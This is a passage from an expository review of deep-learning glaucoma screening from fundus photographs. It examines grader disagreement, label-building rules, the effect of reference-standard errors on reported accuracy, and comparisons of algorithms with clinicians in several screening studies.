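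Measurements like these can still be useful for research. In *The OHTS Reproducibility of Cup Disk Ratio*, Feuer (2002) judged horizontal cup-to-disc ratios from the Ocular Hypertension Treatment Study reproducible enough to study how the ratio relates to the outlook for people with raised eye pressure. Such a study can average over many patients, so an error of 0.1 in one eye does little harm, whereas in screening the same error can decide whether a person sees a specialist.

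Outlining does not guarantee consistency either. In *Accuracy of computer-assisted vertical cup-to-disk ratio grading for glaucoma screening* (Snyder, Nam and colleagues, 2019), five ophthalmologists estimated the VCDR by eye in 200 photographs, with an intraclass correlation of 0.79. Two of them also drew ellipses around the cup and disc in a computer program that calculated the ratio, but they still had to decide where the cup ended. Their agreement was 0.73 by eye and 0.44 with the program, although the second figure is very uncertain. Agreement among eight graders who were not ophthalmologists was also slightly lower with the program (0.44) than without it (0.51), and they took almost twice as long when using it. These eight had received only a short training module, whereas the Philadelphia graders had trained for months.

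Perfect consistency does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. The Philadelphia graders made no diagnoses, and two people who follow the same rule can place the edge of a cup in the same wrong position. A healthy large disc can also have a large cup that every grader measures correctly. In Snyder and colleagues' study, an automated algorithm gave identical ratios whenever it processed the same photograph twice, but its agreement with the median estimate of the five ophthalmologists was only 0.36, lower than that of seven of the eight graders working by eye.

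## How disagreement enters the labels of training and test sets

A network that classifies photographs usually needs one label per photograph, in both training and testing. Because clinicians disagree, whoever builds a dataset must choose a rule for combining several opinions into one label. Every rule removes some errors and leaves others, and many published datasets contain only the final label.

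### From several opinions to one label

The cheapest way to label photographs is to have one reader grade each one. If the same person grades every photograph, the labels follow one threshold but contain all of that person's random errors. If several readers divide the photographs, each label also depends on which reader graded it.

Some datasets come with little information about how they were labelled. Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, audited a public collection of 5,318 photographs from two eye hospitals in Faridpur, Bangladesh. Its creators mention expert supervision, but not how many people labelled the images or how well they agreed. The audit found 464 groups of identical images with conflicting diagnoses, 942 images in total. Three of the nine categories (glaucoma, myopia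 and healthy) accounted for 332 of these groups. It is unclear whether clinicians had disagreed or someone had misfiled copies. Either way, an algorithm that gives identical photographs the same answer must contradict at least one label in each group, so its accuracy on the full collection cannot exceed about 91%.

A majority vote cancels some random errors. If each reader is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a vote of three is right about 90% of the time and a vote of five about 94%. Voting does not help with errors that most readers share, such as mistaking large healthy cups for glaucoma. It also hides how much the readers disagreed, since a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. Datasets also have to reconcile different outlines of the cup and disc. According to *FunduSegmenter* (2025), IDRiD's two annotators discussed their differences, RIM-ONE-r3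 averaged five outlines, and REFUGE took a majority vote among seven specialists.

Under arbitration, two readers label each photograph and a senior reader decides only when they disagree. This saves the senior reader's time, but photographs that both readers mislabel never reach arbitration. If each reader detects 75% of glaucoma and their errors are independent, both will miss about 6% of cases.

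In practice, readers' errors are not independent. In *REFUGE Challenge* (2019), two glaucoma experts judged test photographs without any clinical information. Even where they agreed, they missed 15% of the glaucoma cases. If each expert alone had a sensitivity of 85% and their errors were independent, they would have missed only about 3% of these cases. An arbiter who saw only the disputed photographs would have corrected none of these misses.

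A panel can also meet to discuss definitions and difficult cases. *Clinically aligned artificial intelligence for glaucoma diagnosis* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Taiwanese hospital where at least three glaucoma specialists labelled each photograph and a majority vote decided the label. The specialists first met to agree on definitions, and later on how to handle difficult images. After the second meeting, disagreement about glaucoma fell from 39% to 23% of photographs, and disagreement about the VCDR from 43% to 32%. The specialists did not relabel the earlier photographs, so differences between the earlier and later photographs may explain part of the improvement.

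Specialists and software can make the same mistake when they use the same definition of glaucoma. Chung and colleagues counted an eye as glaucomatous if it had a vertical cup-to-disc ratio of at least 0.7, a very thin rim or a visible nerve fibre layer defect, and their software applied the same rule. Both the specialists and the software would therefore label a large healthy disc with a ratio of 0.7 as glaucoma, and the test would count the software's answer as correct.

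The most demanding rule is to take the diagnosis from a full examination, including visual field tests, OCT and the patient's history. This can prevent a wrong label based on a misleading photograph, but some eyes will then be labeled as having glaucoma although their photographs show no clear damage. An algorithm given only the photograph will be scored as wrong when it misses them. Clinicians also disagree about full examinations, as the three specialists in Wenzhou did. Applying a fixed formula to the test results avoids that disagreement, but someone must choose the formula. *Labeling matters*, a study of software for detecting worsening visual fields, found that the choice of formula strongly affected how well the software appeared to perform.

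### Annotation records from Egypt, Thailand and China

A few datasets include records of the opinions behind their labels. One is GlaucomaEgy, a national Egyptian set of 39,449 photographs that Nawar, Soliman and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DiffuPT*. Two ophthalmologists specialising in glaucoma graded each photograph, and a more experienced specialist settled disagreements. The 37,253 gradable photographs each received one of three final grades.

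| Final grade | Photographs | Graders disagreed on whether the image was gradable | Arbiter sided with one grader | Arbiter overruled both graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-glaucoma | 33,633 | 4.3% | 7.0% | 0.06% |
| Suspicious | 2,081 | 9.8% | 40.8% | 2.7% |
| Glaucoma | 1,539 | 12.6% | 41.5% | 3.2% |

Graders disagreed about the grade far more often in eyes finally called suspicious or glaucomatous (41%) than in eyes finally called non-glaucomatous (7%), but the two rates measure slightly different things. Nawar and colleagues later merged "suspicious" and "glaucoma" into a single category, referable glaucoma. When the arbiter sided with one grader and chose "non-glaucoma", the other grader must have chosen "suspicious" or "glaucoma", so the two disagreed about referral. The 41% also includes photographs that one grader called suspicious and the other glaucomatous, so the rate of disagreement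 about referral in these eyes is lower than 41%, by an unknown amount.

Graders also disagreed more often about the quality of photographs of diseased eyes. Age may be part of the reason. People aged 60 or over accounted for 52% of the glaucoma photographs but 24% of the non-glaucoma ones, and older people more often have cataracts, which blur the image.

The Thai dataset GlauCUTU separates unanimous from disputed labels. At least three ophthalmologists classified each of its 9,380 photographs as glaucoma, suspect or no glaucoma (Sangchocanonta, Pooprasert and colleagues, 2025, *Optimizing deep learning models for glaucoma screening with vision transformers*). The graders all agreed on 5,570 photographs, while the other 3,810 had only a majority label. Suspects made up 6.3% of the first group and 23.5% of the second. Only 28% of suspects had a unanimous label, compared with 66% of glaucoma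 cases and 63% of eyes without glaucoma, partly because "suspect" is the middle category and a grader can depart from it in either direction.

A Chinese test set allows a comparison of grader disagreement on glaucoma with that on two other eye diseases. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Using deep leaning models to detect ophthalmic diseases*, asked five glaucoma specialists to label 300 photographs for referable glaucoma. Five retinal specialists labelled the same photographs for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina from diabetes, and for late wet macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. The reference standard for each disease was its five specialists' majority label. The table compares the 1,500 individual readings for each disease with that majority.

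| Disease | Agreement with the majority | Flagged against the majority | Cleared against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referable glaucoma | 92.8% | 94 | 14 |
| Referable diabetic retinopathy | 96.5% | 6 | 45 |
| Late wet macular degeneration | 98.1% | 12 | 16 |

Specialists disagreed with the majority about twice as often on glaucoma as on diabetic retinopathy. On glaucoma, they usually disagreed by flagging disease when the majority did not, the opposite of the pattern for diabetic retinopathy. They flagged glaucoma 310 times, compared with 230 if they had always agreed with the majority, so labels from a single specialist would on average have contained about 35% more glaucoma than the panel's.

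Agreement would probably be lower on photographs from an ordinary clinic, because Li and colleagues excluded poor images and used only photographs that had already received three matching grades. Each specialist's own vote also counted towards the majority, which would raise the measured agreement. Even among these selected photographs, there were eight out of 300 on which at least 80% of the 52 other participants, mostly general ophthalmologists, disagreed with the specialists' majority about one of the three diseases.

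### How a faulty reference distorts a score

Errors in the reference standard can make an excellent algorithm look poor, especially in screening. Suppose 500 of 10,000 eyes have glaucoma, and the reference standard misses 20% of these and labels 3% of the healthy eyes as glaucomatous.

| | Labelled glaucoma | Labelled healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes with glaucoma | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Healthy eyes | 285 | 9,215 | 9,500 |
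| Total | 685 | 9,315 | 10,000 |

A perfect algorithm flags exactly the 500 eyes with glaucoma. The reference labels 685 eyes as glaucoma but includes only 400 of these 500, so the algorithm's measured sensitivity is 400/685, or 58%. The algorithm clears 9,215 of the 9,315 eyes labelled healthy, so its measured specificity is 99%. Although the algorithm misses no glaucoma, the study would report that it misses about two-fifths of cases.

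Most of the drop in measured sensitivity comes from the small error rate on healthy eyes. If the reference still missed 20% of glaucoma but never mislabelled a healthy eye, the perfect algorithm's measured sensitivity would be 100%. If it found every case of glaucoma but still mislabelled 3% of healthy eyes, measured sensitivity would be only 64%. Screening includes so many healthy eyes that even when a small share are mislabelled, their number can be comparable to the number of real cases.

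In a set where half the eyes have glaucoma, the same error rates in the reference would instead give the perfect algorithm a measured sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 83%. Errors by the same labelling team could therefore make an algorithm seem to miss disease in a screening study and to raise false alarms in a clinic.

An algorithm that copied the reference's mistakes would score 100% on both measures, even though it missed 100 real cases and referred 285 healthy people. This is a particular risk when the same graders label the training and test sets, because the algorithm can learn their errors and be scored as correct for repeating them.

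Software that looks for wrong labels works best when there are few of them. Park and Park (2026), in *Task-Agnostic Noisy Label Detection via Standardized Loss Aggregation*, used JustRAIGS, a public set of 101,423 photographs labelled by two graders, with a specialist settling disagreements. Their method repeatedly divides the photographs into five groups, trains a simple classifier on four and tests it on the fifth. A photograph gets a high suspicion score if the classifier's errors tend to be unusually large on the test groups that include it.

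The researchers tested the method by reversing some labels at random. After 1,000 rounds, the AUC for telling reversed labels from untouched ones was 0.94 with 0.1% of labels reversed, 0.62 with 5%, and 0.57 with 10%, which is barely better than guessing. More rounds improved the results. Real mistakes are probably harder to find than random reversals because they cluster in borderline eyes, where a high score may mean only that the photograph is ambiguous.

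### Leaving out disputed photographs

Some researchers avoid doubtful labels by dropping the photographs on which graders disagree. This raises test scores without improving the algorithm. Suppose an algorithm is right on 95% of 800 clear photographs and 65% of 200 disputed ones. Its accuracy is 89% on the full set and 95% without the disputed photographs. It scores lower on disputed photographs because they are harder to classify and because their labels are more often wrong, so even a correct answer can be counted as an error.

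In the Thai study by Sangchocanonta and colleagues, the average AUC was about 92% on photographs with unanimous labels and between 68% and 73% on those with only a majority label. They trained separate models for the two groups, so differences in the training labels may also have contributed to the gap. When *REFUGE Challenge* counted only the photographs on which its two human experts agreed, their joint accuracy also rose, to 92%. Their sensitivity did not change, so the gain came from higher accuracy on healthy eyes.

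Dropping disputed photographs also changes the mix of patients. In the Egyptian set, removing every photograph whose grade was disputed would discard 44% of the suspicious and glaucomatous eyes but 7% of the others. The share of suspicious and glaucomatous eyes would fall from 9.7% to 6.1%, and the remaining ones would be easier to recognise. A screening clinic cannot turn away patients whose photographs graders would disagree about, so a score on undisputed photographs overstates the performance the clinic can expect.

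### Five graders, five thresholds

The Indian dataset *Chákṣu* (Kumar, Seelamantula and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,345 photographs taken with three brands of camera. Three glaucoma specialists and two general ophthalmologists each outlined the cup and disc in every photograph and decided whether the eye was glaucomatous. The dataset includes all five decisions as well as the majority vote, so researchers can see how individual graders influence software.

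The five graders differed widely in strictness. *Methodology for Applying Deep Learning Algorithms for Glaucoma Identification* (Virbukaitė, 2025) reports that they diagnosed glaucoma in 200, 347, 166, 202 and 101 of the 1,074 photographs from one camera. The second and fifth graders must therefore have disagreed about at least 246 photographs (23%).

A network trained on one grader's decisions would learn that grader's threshold. Training moves the network's score for a disc towards the share of similar discs labelled as glaucoma. If one grader flagged 60% of discs with a certain appearance, the score for such a disc would approach 0.6. If another grader flagged 20% of them, a network trained on that grader's labels would give a score near 0.2. With a referral threshold of 0.5, only the first network's score would lead to a referral, although both networks had learned their labels correctly.

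A developer can correct for differences in how strict graders are by changing the referral threshold, provided they have a better reference to set it by. Changing the threshold will not correct for differences in how graders rank discs, which can arise when one grader finds the cup's edge by colour and another by the bends in the vessels.

Graders' habits also carry over to networks trained on their outlines. Virbukaitė trained a separate network on each Chákṣu grader's outlines, and the networks produced significantly different cup-to-disc ratios. The rule for merging outlines can also change the ratio. Kumar and colleagues compared several rules on 810 photographs. One kept only the area that all five graders had included, while another, called STAPLE, weighted the graders by their estimated reliability. The horizontal cup-to-disc ratios from these two rules differed by 0.13 on average,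 but a majority vote and a median outline gave nearly identical vertical ratios, differing by 0.002 on average.

### Keeping every grader's label

Researchers can also keep the graders' separate opinions and use their disagreement in training. Galdran and González Ballester (2024) did this with the JustRAIGS labels in *Data-Centric Label Smoothing for Explainable Glaucoma Screening from Eye Fundus Images*. If both graders called an eye glaucomatous, its label was 1. If they disagreed, the label was 0.85 when the specialist decided on glaucoma and 0.15 when the specialist decided against it. Training on these softened labels discourages the network from giving very confident scores to disputed photographs.

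The benefit for screening was small. At a specificity of 95%, average sensitivity over five training runs was 93.3% with the softened labels and 93.0% with the final labels alone. Softening every label by the same amount, whether or not graders disagreed, reduced sensitivity to 92.2%. The method helped more with the ten individual signs of glaucoma that graders had marked, such as rim defects, where the error rate fell from 22% to 15%. Some of that improvement may have come from extra training data, since the softened labels let the researchers use annotations they would otherwise have discarded. The organisers of the challenge for which they built the system did not score signs on which graders disagreed, so the challenge results could not show whether the method helped with the hardest signs.

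Mixing graders' outlines has had less success. Virbukaitė also trained networks on outlines chosen at random from all five Chákṣu graders. For every grader and camera, the mixed network matched the grader's cup outlines less closely than a network trained on that grader alone, which is unsurprising because one outline cannot match five different ones. Virbukaitė reports that the mixed network's VCDRs nevertheless agreed well with those of all five graders. But on one of the three cameras they differed significantly from those of four graders, and the lack of significant differences elsewhere is weak evidence of agreement because each camera had only 50 test photographs.

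A network can instead produce a range of outlines. *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2025) used all seven ophthalmologists' cup outlines from REFUGE2, an expanded version of REFUGE, to train a model that generates many plausible outlines for one photograph. Its tests measured how well the generated outlines matched the graders' own, including their variety, but not whether they improved glaucoma diagnosis. *Opinions Vary?* (2022) aimed to improve diagnosis and gave more weight to graders whose outlines helped a network identify glaucoma. That approach needs a trustworthy diagnosis to start with, so the difficulty of establishing a reference standard applies to the diagnosis instead of the outlines.

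Separate labels are also useful for testing. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues for scoring medical software against probabilities instead of majority votes. If three of five graders flag an eye, the reference becomes 0.6, and an algorithm that outputs 0 or 1 loses marks. The paper acknowledges that evidence is still lacking on whether training with such uncertainty improves these scores. A probability calculated from votes also would not correct an error that all the graders share.

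Individual decisions also show which graders tend to miss glaucoma and which tend to diagnose it too often. In *MPD²-Router*, Zhan (2026) used the five Chákṣu graders' decisions to train a system that chooses whether to pass a case to a person and, if so, to whom. A majority label would not have been enough, because it doesn't identify which graders were wrong. Zhan had to construct partly artificial decisions for REFUGE, which supplied outlines from seven specialists but not their separate diagnoses.

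## Algorithms and clinicians compared on the same patients

An algorithm's accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how well clinicians do on the same photographs. Studies in Los Angeles, Bangalore, Norfolk and Lisbon made that comparison, each with a different standard for the right answer. In all four, the software did about as well as the clinicians or better, but the size of any lead depends on that standard and on how readily the clinicians referred patients.

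### Los Angeles: 13 clinicians and a balanced test

Los Angeles County screens patients with diabetes by photographing their retinas at 17 sites. A team of 21 certified optometrists reads the photographs, mainly for diabetic retinopathy but also for referable glaucoma, which the programme defines as a cup-to-disc ratio of at least 0.6. In *Comparison of Deep Learning and Clinician Performance for Detecting Referable Glaucoma*, Nguyen, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) developed a convolutional network from the optometrists' decisions on 11,998 photographs of 5,616 patients. (The 12,998 in the abstract includes the test photographs.) The optometrists recorded one decision per patient, so when only one eye had a large cup, both eyes were labelled "referable" in training.

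The test set contained 1,000 photographs of 500 other patients, half of whom the optometrists had flagged. Thirteen clinicians read the same photographs: seven general ophthalmologists, four glaucoma specialists, a neuro-ophthalmologist and an optometrist. Each clinician first saw 20 example photographs for every cup-to-disc ratio from 0.2 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1. The researchers scored the algorithm and the clinicians twice, against the optometrists' original decisions and against the majority vote of three glaucoma specialists.

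| Reference | Algorithm's AUC | Algorithm's sensitivity and specificity | Clinicians' sensitivity | Clinicians' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 0.93 | 89% and 83% | 33–99% | 68–98% |
| Screening optometrists | 0.92 | 86% and 83% | 32–91% | 61–98% |

One clinician missed two-thirds of the patients whom the specialists would have referred. Much of this is probably because the clinician was strict about whom to refer. If the clinician with a sensitivity of 33% was also the one with a specificity of 98%, that clinician's threshold under signal detection theory was about 2.1, compared with 1.0 for the algorithm. The clinician would also have been somewhat worse at telling patients the specialists would refer from those they would not, with a score of 1.6 compared with the algorithm's 2.2.

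One glaucoma specialist may have outperformed the algorithm in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, although they conclude that it matched or exceeded every independent clinician. The 13 clinicians included four glaucoma specialists, three of whom also formed the reference panel. The fourth had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 79% against the panel, a total of 177%. The researchers set the algorithm's threshold to maximize its own total, which was 172%, so no other threshold would have brought it level with this specialist. With 500 patients, however, the gap could be due to chance. When the researchers scored single eyes instead of patients, the totals were 172% for the specialist and 170% for the algorithm.

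Neither sensitivity nor specificity was significantly correlated with years of experience. With so few clinicians, only a strong correlation (above about 0.55) would have reached significance, but the result agrees with Hadwin and colleagues' finding among UK optometrists. Clinicians with practice at this particular task also differed in their readings. Six of the programme's own optometrists had each read at least 70 of the test photographs in their normal work, and their specificity against the specialists' vote ranged from 32% to 87%.

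The balanced test set makes the algorithm's referrals look more accurate than they would be in screening. In the test, about 84% of the patients it flagged were referable. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a cup-to-disc ratio of 0.6 or more, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 89 correct referrals and 153 wrong ones, so only 37% of referrals would be correct.

A correct referral in this study also means that the patient has a large cup, and many people with large cups do not have glaucoma. Between 2016 and 2018 the county's programme referred 817 patients for possible glaucoma. Of the 534 who attended an examination, 131 (25%) had glaucoma. Nguyen and colleagues did not use examination results for the test patients, so their study measures how closely software and clinicians match other people's readings of the photographs, not which of them would find more glaucoma.

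### Bangalore: the same algorithm against two references

Rao, Shroff and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of an offline, artificial intelligence system for referable glaucoma screening*, tested software that runs offline on a smartphone-based fundus camera. Several of the researchers work for the companies that make it. At an eye hospital in Bangalore, three glaucoma specialists diagnosed each patient from a full examination, which included eye pressure, OCT and, for new patients, a visual field test. Of the 243 patients analysed, 111 had glaucoma, 56 were suspected of having it and 76 were normal. Only confirmed glaucoma counted as referable.

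The same three specialists also graded two sets of photographs, one from the smartphone camera and one from a stereoscopic desktop camera, without seeing any clinical information. The researchers then scored the algorithm's results on the smartphone photographs against each set of grades.

| Reference | Patients | Algorithm's sensitivity | Algorithm's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full examination | 243 | 93.7% | 85.6% |
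| Specialists' grades of smartphone photographs | 229 | 100% | 71.0% |
| Specialists' grades of stereoscopic photographs | 233 | 100% | 73.7% |

The algorithm flagged 114 of the 229 patients whose smartphone photographs had an agreed grade. The specialists had graded 67 of these as likely glaucoma, which left 47 apparent false alarms, but full examination showed that 28 of the 47 had glaucoma. Using the photograph grades as the reference therefore counted 28 correct detections as errors and made specificity look about 15 percentage points worse.

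Sensitivity moved in the opposite direction because the photograph grades also hid the algorithm's misses. The algorithm cleared seven patients who had glaucoma on full examination. If the specialists missed the same patients when they read the photographs, the photograph-based comparison would count them as healthy and correctly cleared. The perfect sensitivity in the table means only that the algorithm flagged everyone the specialists had flagged.

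Rao and colleagues report that the algorithm found 104 of the 111 glaucoma cases (94%) and the specialists found 67 (60%) from photographs alone. This comparison slightly overstates the difference because the specialists' 67 cases came only from the 229 patients with agreed grades. The study's other counts imply that 97 to 102 of those patients had glaucoma. Of these, the algorithm found 95 and the specialists found 67 (about two-thirds).

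The specialists were also much stricter than the algorithm. The counts imply that all 67 patients they graded as likely glaucoma had the disease, whereas the algorithm raised 19 false alarms. The specialists placed another 45 patients in a middle category, "disc suspect". If they had referred these patients too, they would have found between 85 and 92 cases, with 20 to 27 false alarms, and the algorithm would still have performed slightly better.

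Rao and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have learned to use changes too subtle for the human eye. It flagged 21 patients whose photographs the specialists had graded as unlikely to show glaucoma, and ten of them had the disease, which gives some support to this idea.

The software also has a middle category for some discs with large cups, which it labels as suspect. It recommends a non-urgent visit to an ophthalmologist for these patients, but the study counted them as not referred. Counting them as referrals would bring the total to 163 of the 243 patients, raising sensitivity to 96% and lowering specificity to 58%, although many of the extra referrals were glaucoma suspects who need monitoring anyway.

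### Norfolk: estimating one ratio

The narrower Norfolk comparison tested how well software and trained graders estimated the VCDR, and how well each estimate separated people with glaucoma from people without it. Khawaja and colleagues presented the results at the American Academy of Ophthalmology's meeting in October 2025. HealthDay (2025) reports that they used photographs of 6,304 people, 696 of whom (11%) had glaucoma or suspected glaucoma in at least one eye. The software's estimates had an AUC of 0.88 for right eyes and 0.90 for left eyes, compared with 0.79 and 0.81 for the graders' estimates.

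HealthDay's *AI Outperforms Human Experts in Detecting Glaucoma* treated these AUCs as the percentage of patients correctly identified. An AUC measures how well a test ranks eyes with glaucoma above eyes without it. The difference matters in this sample because calling all 6,304 people healthy would have been correct for about 89% of them while missing every case.

Random error in the graders' estimates could explain the gap. Suppose the ratios in affected and unaffected eyes follow bell curves of equal width, and the software's ratios have a standard deviation of 0.10 within each group. An additional random error of about 0.11 in the graders' estimates would then lower the AUC from 0.88 to 0.79. Errors of that size are plausible because experts in earlier studies differed by up to 0.2 on the same disc.

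Graders also got no credit in the comparison for spotting signs other than a large VCDR, such as a notch in the rim. In a study by Chung and colleagues in Taiwan, software that used only the VCDR found 35% of the discs that specialists had labelled as damaged. A classifier for nerve fibre layer defects found 85%, though with more false alarms.

The conditions in Norfolk were also favourable. *Crowdsourcing as a Novel Technique for Retinal Fundus Photography Classification* reports that the cohort was mostly white and that the photographs were taken with one model of camera, using eye drops to widen the pupils. Many screening programmes do not use these drops, and smaller pupils tend to give darker, less complete images.

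### Lisbon: a comparison during screening

Lima-Cabrita, Wehbi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based glaucoma screening in primary care*, compared software with experts in an actual screening programme. They invited randomly selected people aged 55 to 65 from primary-care lists in Lisbon, and 671 attended. Most (84%) had diabetes, because they added the programme to existing diabetic eye screening. The software, MONA-GLC, gave each person a risk score from a fundus photograph, and the researchers set the referral threshold before the study. They also referred anyone with an eye pressure of 24 mmHg or more.

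Six glaucoma experts, working in pairs, read the photographs without seeing the software's score or any clinical information. A third expert settled disagreements. The researchers invited everyone flagged by the software, the pressure reading or the experts to an examination with a visual field test. Forty people turned out to have glaucoma.

| | Algorithm | Experts after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
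| People referred, of 671 | 66 | 118 |
| Glaucoma cases found, of 40 | 31 | 30 |
| Specificity | 95% | 91% |
| Positive predictive value | 53% | 36% |

The algorithm found about as much glaucoma as the experts while making little more than half as many referrals. It therefore sent fewer healthy people to hospital, which in screening can matter as much as a small gain in sensitivity. These accuracy figures cover 629 people, because 42 of the 159 invited to an examination did not attend.

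The two experts in a pair disagreed about whether to refer 203 of the 671 people (30%), and agreed to refer only 31. These counts imply a kappa of about 0.05 if the two experts referred equally often, and no more than 0.17 if they did not. That is similar to or lower than the agreement among the specialists in Wenzhou. The experts disagreed this much on referral even though the researchers had chosen all six for their close agreement on the VCDR in a pilot set, with an intraclass correlation above 0.8.

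Lima-Cabrita and colleagues state that a single expert would have referred 234 people (35%), but this is the number flagged by at least one expert in the pair. In each disagreement only one of the two experts wanted a referral, so a single expert would have referred about 133 people (20%) on average. This is still twice as many as the algorithm referred.

The study probably overstates the sensitivity of both the algorithm and the experts. It counted 512 people as free of glaucoma without a further examination because the software, the pressure reading and the experts had all passed them. If 2% of them had the disease, there would be about 10 more cases, and sensitivity would fall from 78% to 62% for the algorithm and from 75% to 60% for the experts. The difference between the two would hardly change, and neither would their specificities.

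*A generalizable deep learning regression model for automated glaucoma screening* reports sensitivities of 87% and 90%, both at 95% specificity, for the earlier model from which MONA-GLC derives. The 78% in Lisbon is lower, but it is based on only 40 cases and has a confidence interval of 62% to 89%, so it may not reflect a real decline. Two of the paper's authors have financial ties to the software's maker. They advised on the software, and other researchers collected and analysed the data.

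Randomised trials could show whether software improves a whole screening programme. According to Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials, a trial in Singapore began in November 2025 and aims to assign 1,040 people to AI-assisted screening or the usual human graders, with an ophthalmologist's diagnosis as the reference. In China, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published the protocol for a trial of AI-assisted community screening that randomises groups of people instead of individuals.

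### Pooled accuracy and consistency

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning in Glaucoma Detection and Progression Prediction*, combined results from 42 sets of fundus photographs and found that software detected glaucoma with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 93%. They counted only the best algorithm on each set, which favours the software. Their pooled AUC of 0.90 is also hard to reconcile with these figures, since an ordinary ROC curve through that sensitivity and specificity would have an AUC of at least 0.925.

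Accuracy was lower when researchers tested an algorithm on data from a different source than its training data. The table applies both results to 10,000 people, 3.5% of whom have glaucoma.

| | Internal tests | External tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled sensitivity | 93% | 86% |
| Pooled specificity | 95% | 88% |
| Cases missed, of 350 | about 24 | 49 |
| False alarms, of 9,650 healthy people | about 480 | about 1,160 |
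| Positive predictive value | 40% | 21% |

A seven-point drop in each measure therefore doubles the missed cases and more than doubles the false alarms. The two columns include different algorithms, so the gap does not show how much any one algorithm's performance would drop in a new clinic.

The comparisons with clinicians support the claim that a good algorithm can match or beat a typical grader at reading photographs. The benefit depends on which grader it replaces. In Los Angeles, the algorithm would have been much better than the clinician who missed two-thirds of referable patients, and perhaps slightly worse than the fourth glaucoma specialist.

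Software is also more consistent than clinicians. A fixed network normally gives the same photograph the same score every time and applies one threshold to every patient, though a second photograph of the same eye can change the result. In Bangalore, Rao and colleagues photographed 32 eyes three times each, and the algorithm gave the same result all three times for 30 of them.

Consistency can be a drawback when the algorithm is wrong. Lima-Cabrita and colleagues expect later screening rounds to catch some of the cases that the software missed in Lisbon. If its misses were independent between rounds, a sensitivity of 78% would leave about 5% of cases undetected after two rounds. But if the disc and the photograph look much the same next time, the software will probably miss the same person again, and the share of cases undetected could stay close to 22%. A different reader or test might be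 more likely to detect these cases.

In Lisbon, the software and the experts had nearly equal sensitivities but missed different patients. The experts found six people with glaucoma whom neither the software nor the pressure reading had flagged. The counts also imply that the software found at least seven whom the experts had missed. How much one reader could correct another depends on how much their errors overlap, which average accuracy does not measure.

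Accuracy can also differ between groups of patients in ways an average does not show. In Lisbon the software's AUC was 0.94 for men and 0.86 for women, and 0.91 for people with diabetes and 0.85 for those without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a real one. The researchers could not compare ethnic groups because 96% of the participants were white.

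### Products in use and rejected photographs

According to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, US regulators have cleared three automated systems for diabetic retinopathy: LumineticsCore, EyeArt and Aeye-DS. This clearance is not evidence that the systems can detect glaucoma, which has different signs and a less certain reference standard. *Early Detection of Glaucoma and Diabetic Retinopathy in Low-Resource Settings* describes Cybersight AI, which covers both diseases and which the charity Orbis International offers free to eye-care professionals in low- and middle-income countries.

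A product's accuracy in use depends partly on what happens when it rejects a photograph. In Bangalore, the software prompted the operator to retake the photograph, with a limit of two attempts. The researchers then excluded 39 of 282 patients because at least one eye still had no acceptable photograph. In Lisbon, the software rejected one eye in each of eight people, and the programme relied on the other eye. The trial's registration, as recorded in Veeva's *Glaucoma Portugal Screening Trial*, keeps people with poor photographs in the overall analysis but excludes them from the comparison of diagnostic accuracy.

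In *Prospective pragmatic trial of automated retinal photography and AI glaucoma screening*, Jan, Joseph and colleagues (2025) tested an automated camera and glaucoma software in Australian general practices. The software could analyse photographs from only 277 of the 414 participants (67%). For these participants, sensitivity was 65% and specificity was 95%.

These figures change when the other 137 people are included. Assuming glaucoma was equally common among them, the programme would find only about 43% of all glaucoma if the clinic sent them home without a referral. If the clinic referred them all, sensitivity would rise to about 77%, but specificity would drop to about 63%. Two products with the same published accuracy could therefore perform very differently if one rejects more photographs, or if clinics handle the rejected ones differently.

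### General-purpose models

General-purpose AI models can also interpret images, and researchers have tested some of them on eye disease. *Applications of Large Language Models in Glaucoma*, a 2026 review, summarises a 2024 test by Mihalache and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 answered 70% of 429 questions correctly. It scored 82% on questions without images and 65% on questions with images. In 2025, Raja and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on patient histories and fundus photographs from a public dataset.

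These results are mainly of historical interest because developers have since released much more capable models. A score on a set of questions is also a poor measure of screening performance, because most eyes screened are healthy and the referral threshold matters. A useful test would give a current model and several clinicians the same unselected photographs, with a full examination as the reference. It should also present each photograph more than once, because a general-purpose model's answer can vary between runs or with the wording of the question, so it may be less consistent than a dedicated network.

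## Results by stage of disease

A single sensitivity figure, such as the pooled 92% from Ling and colleagues, averages over eyes at every stage of glaucoma. Most studies that separate the stages find that software detects advanced disease more reliably than early disease. The same algorithm can therefore have a much higher sensitivity in a study that includes more advanced cases.

### Grading severity from the field and from the disc

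Clinicians usually grade severity by the visual field. The testing machine compares the patient's sensitivity at each point with the normal value for that age, and the average difference is the mean deviation, in decibels (dB). Zero is normal and negative values mean loss. The scale is logarithmic, so at −6 dB the patient needs a light to be about four times as bright as normal, and at −12 dB about 16 times. *OCT-based diagnosis of glaucoma and glaucoma stages using explainable machine learning* gives the usual bands: early glaucoma down to −6 dB, moderate from −6 to −12 dB, and advanced at −12 dB or worse.

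A small, deep defect does most harm in the centre of the visual field, but it may barely change the average loss across the field. Severity in the Hodapp-Parrish-Anderson system therefore also depends on how many points are abnormal and how close they are to the centre, so an eye with a modest average loss can count as severe.

The Disc Damage Likelihood Scale grades the optic disc. The grader measures the disc and compares the width of the rim at its thinnest point with the disc's diameter. If part of the rim is gone, the grade depends on how much of the circumference is missing it. The scale allows for disc size, so a large healthy cup in a large disc should not receive a high grade.

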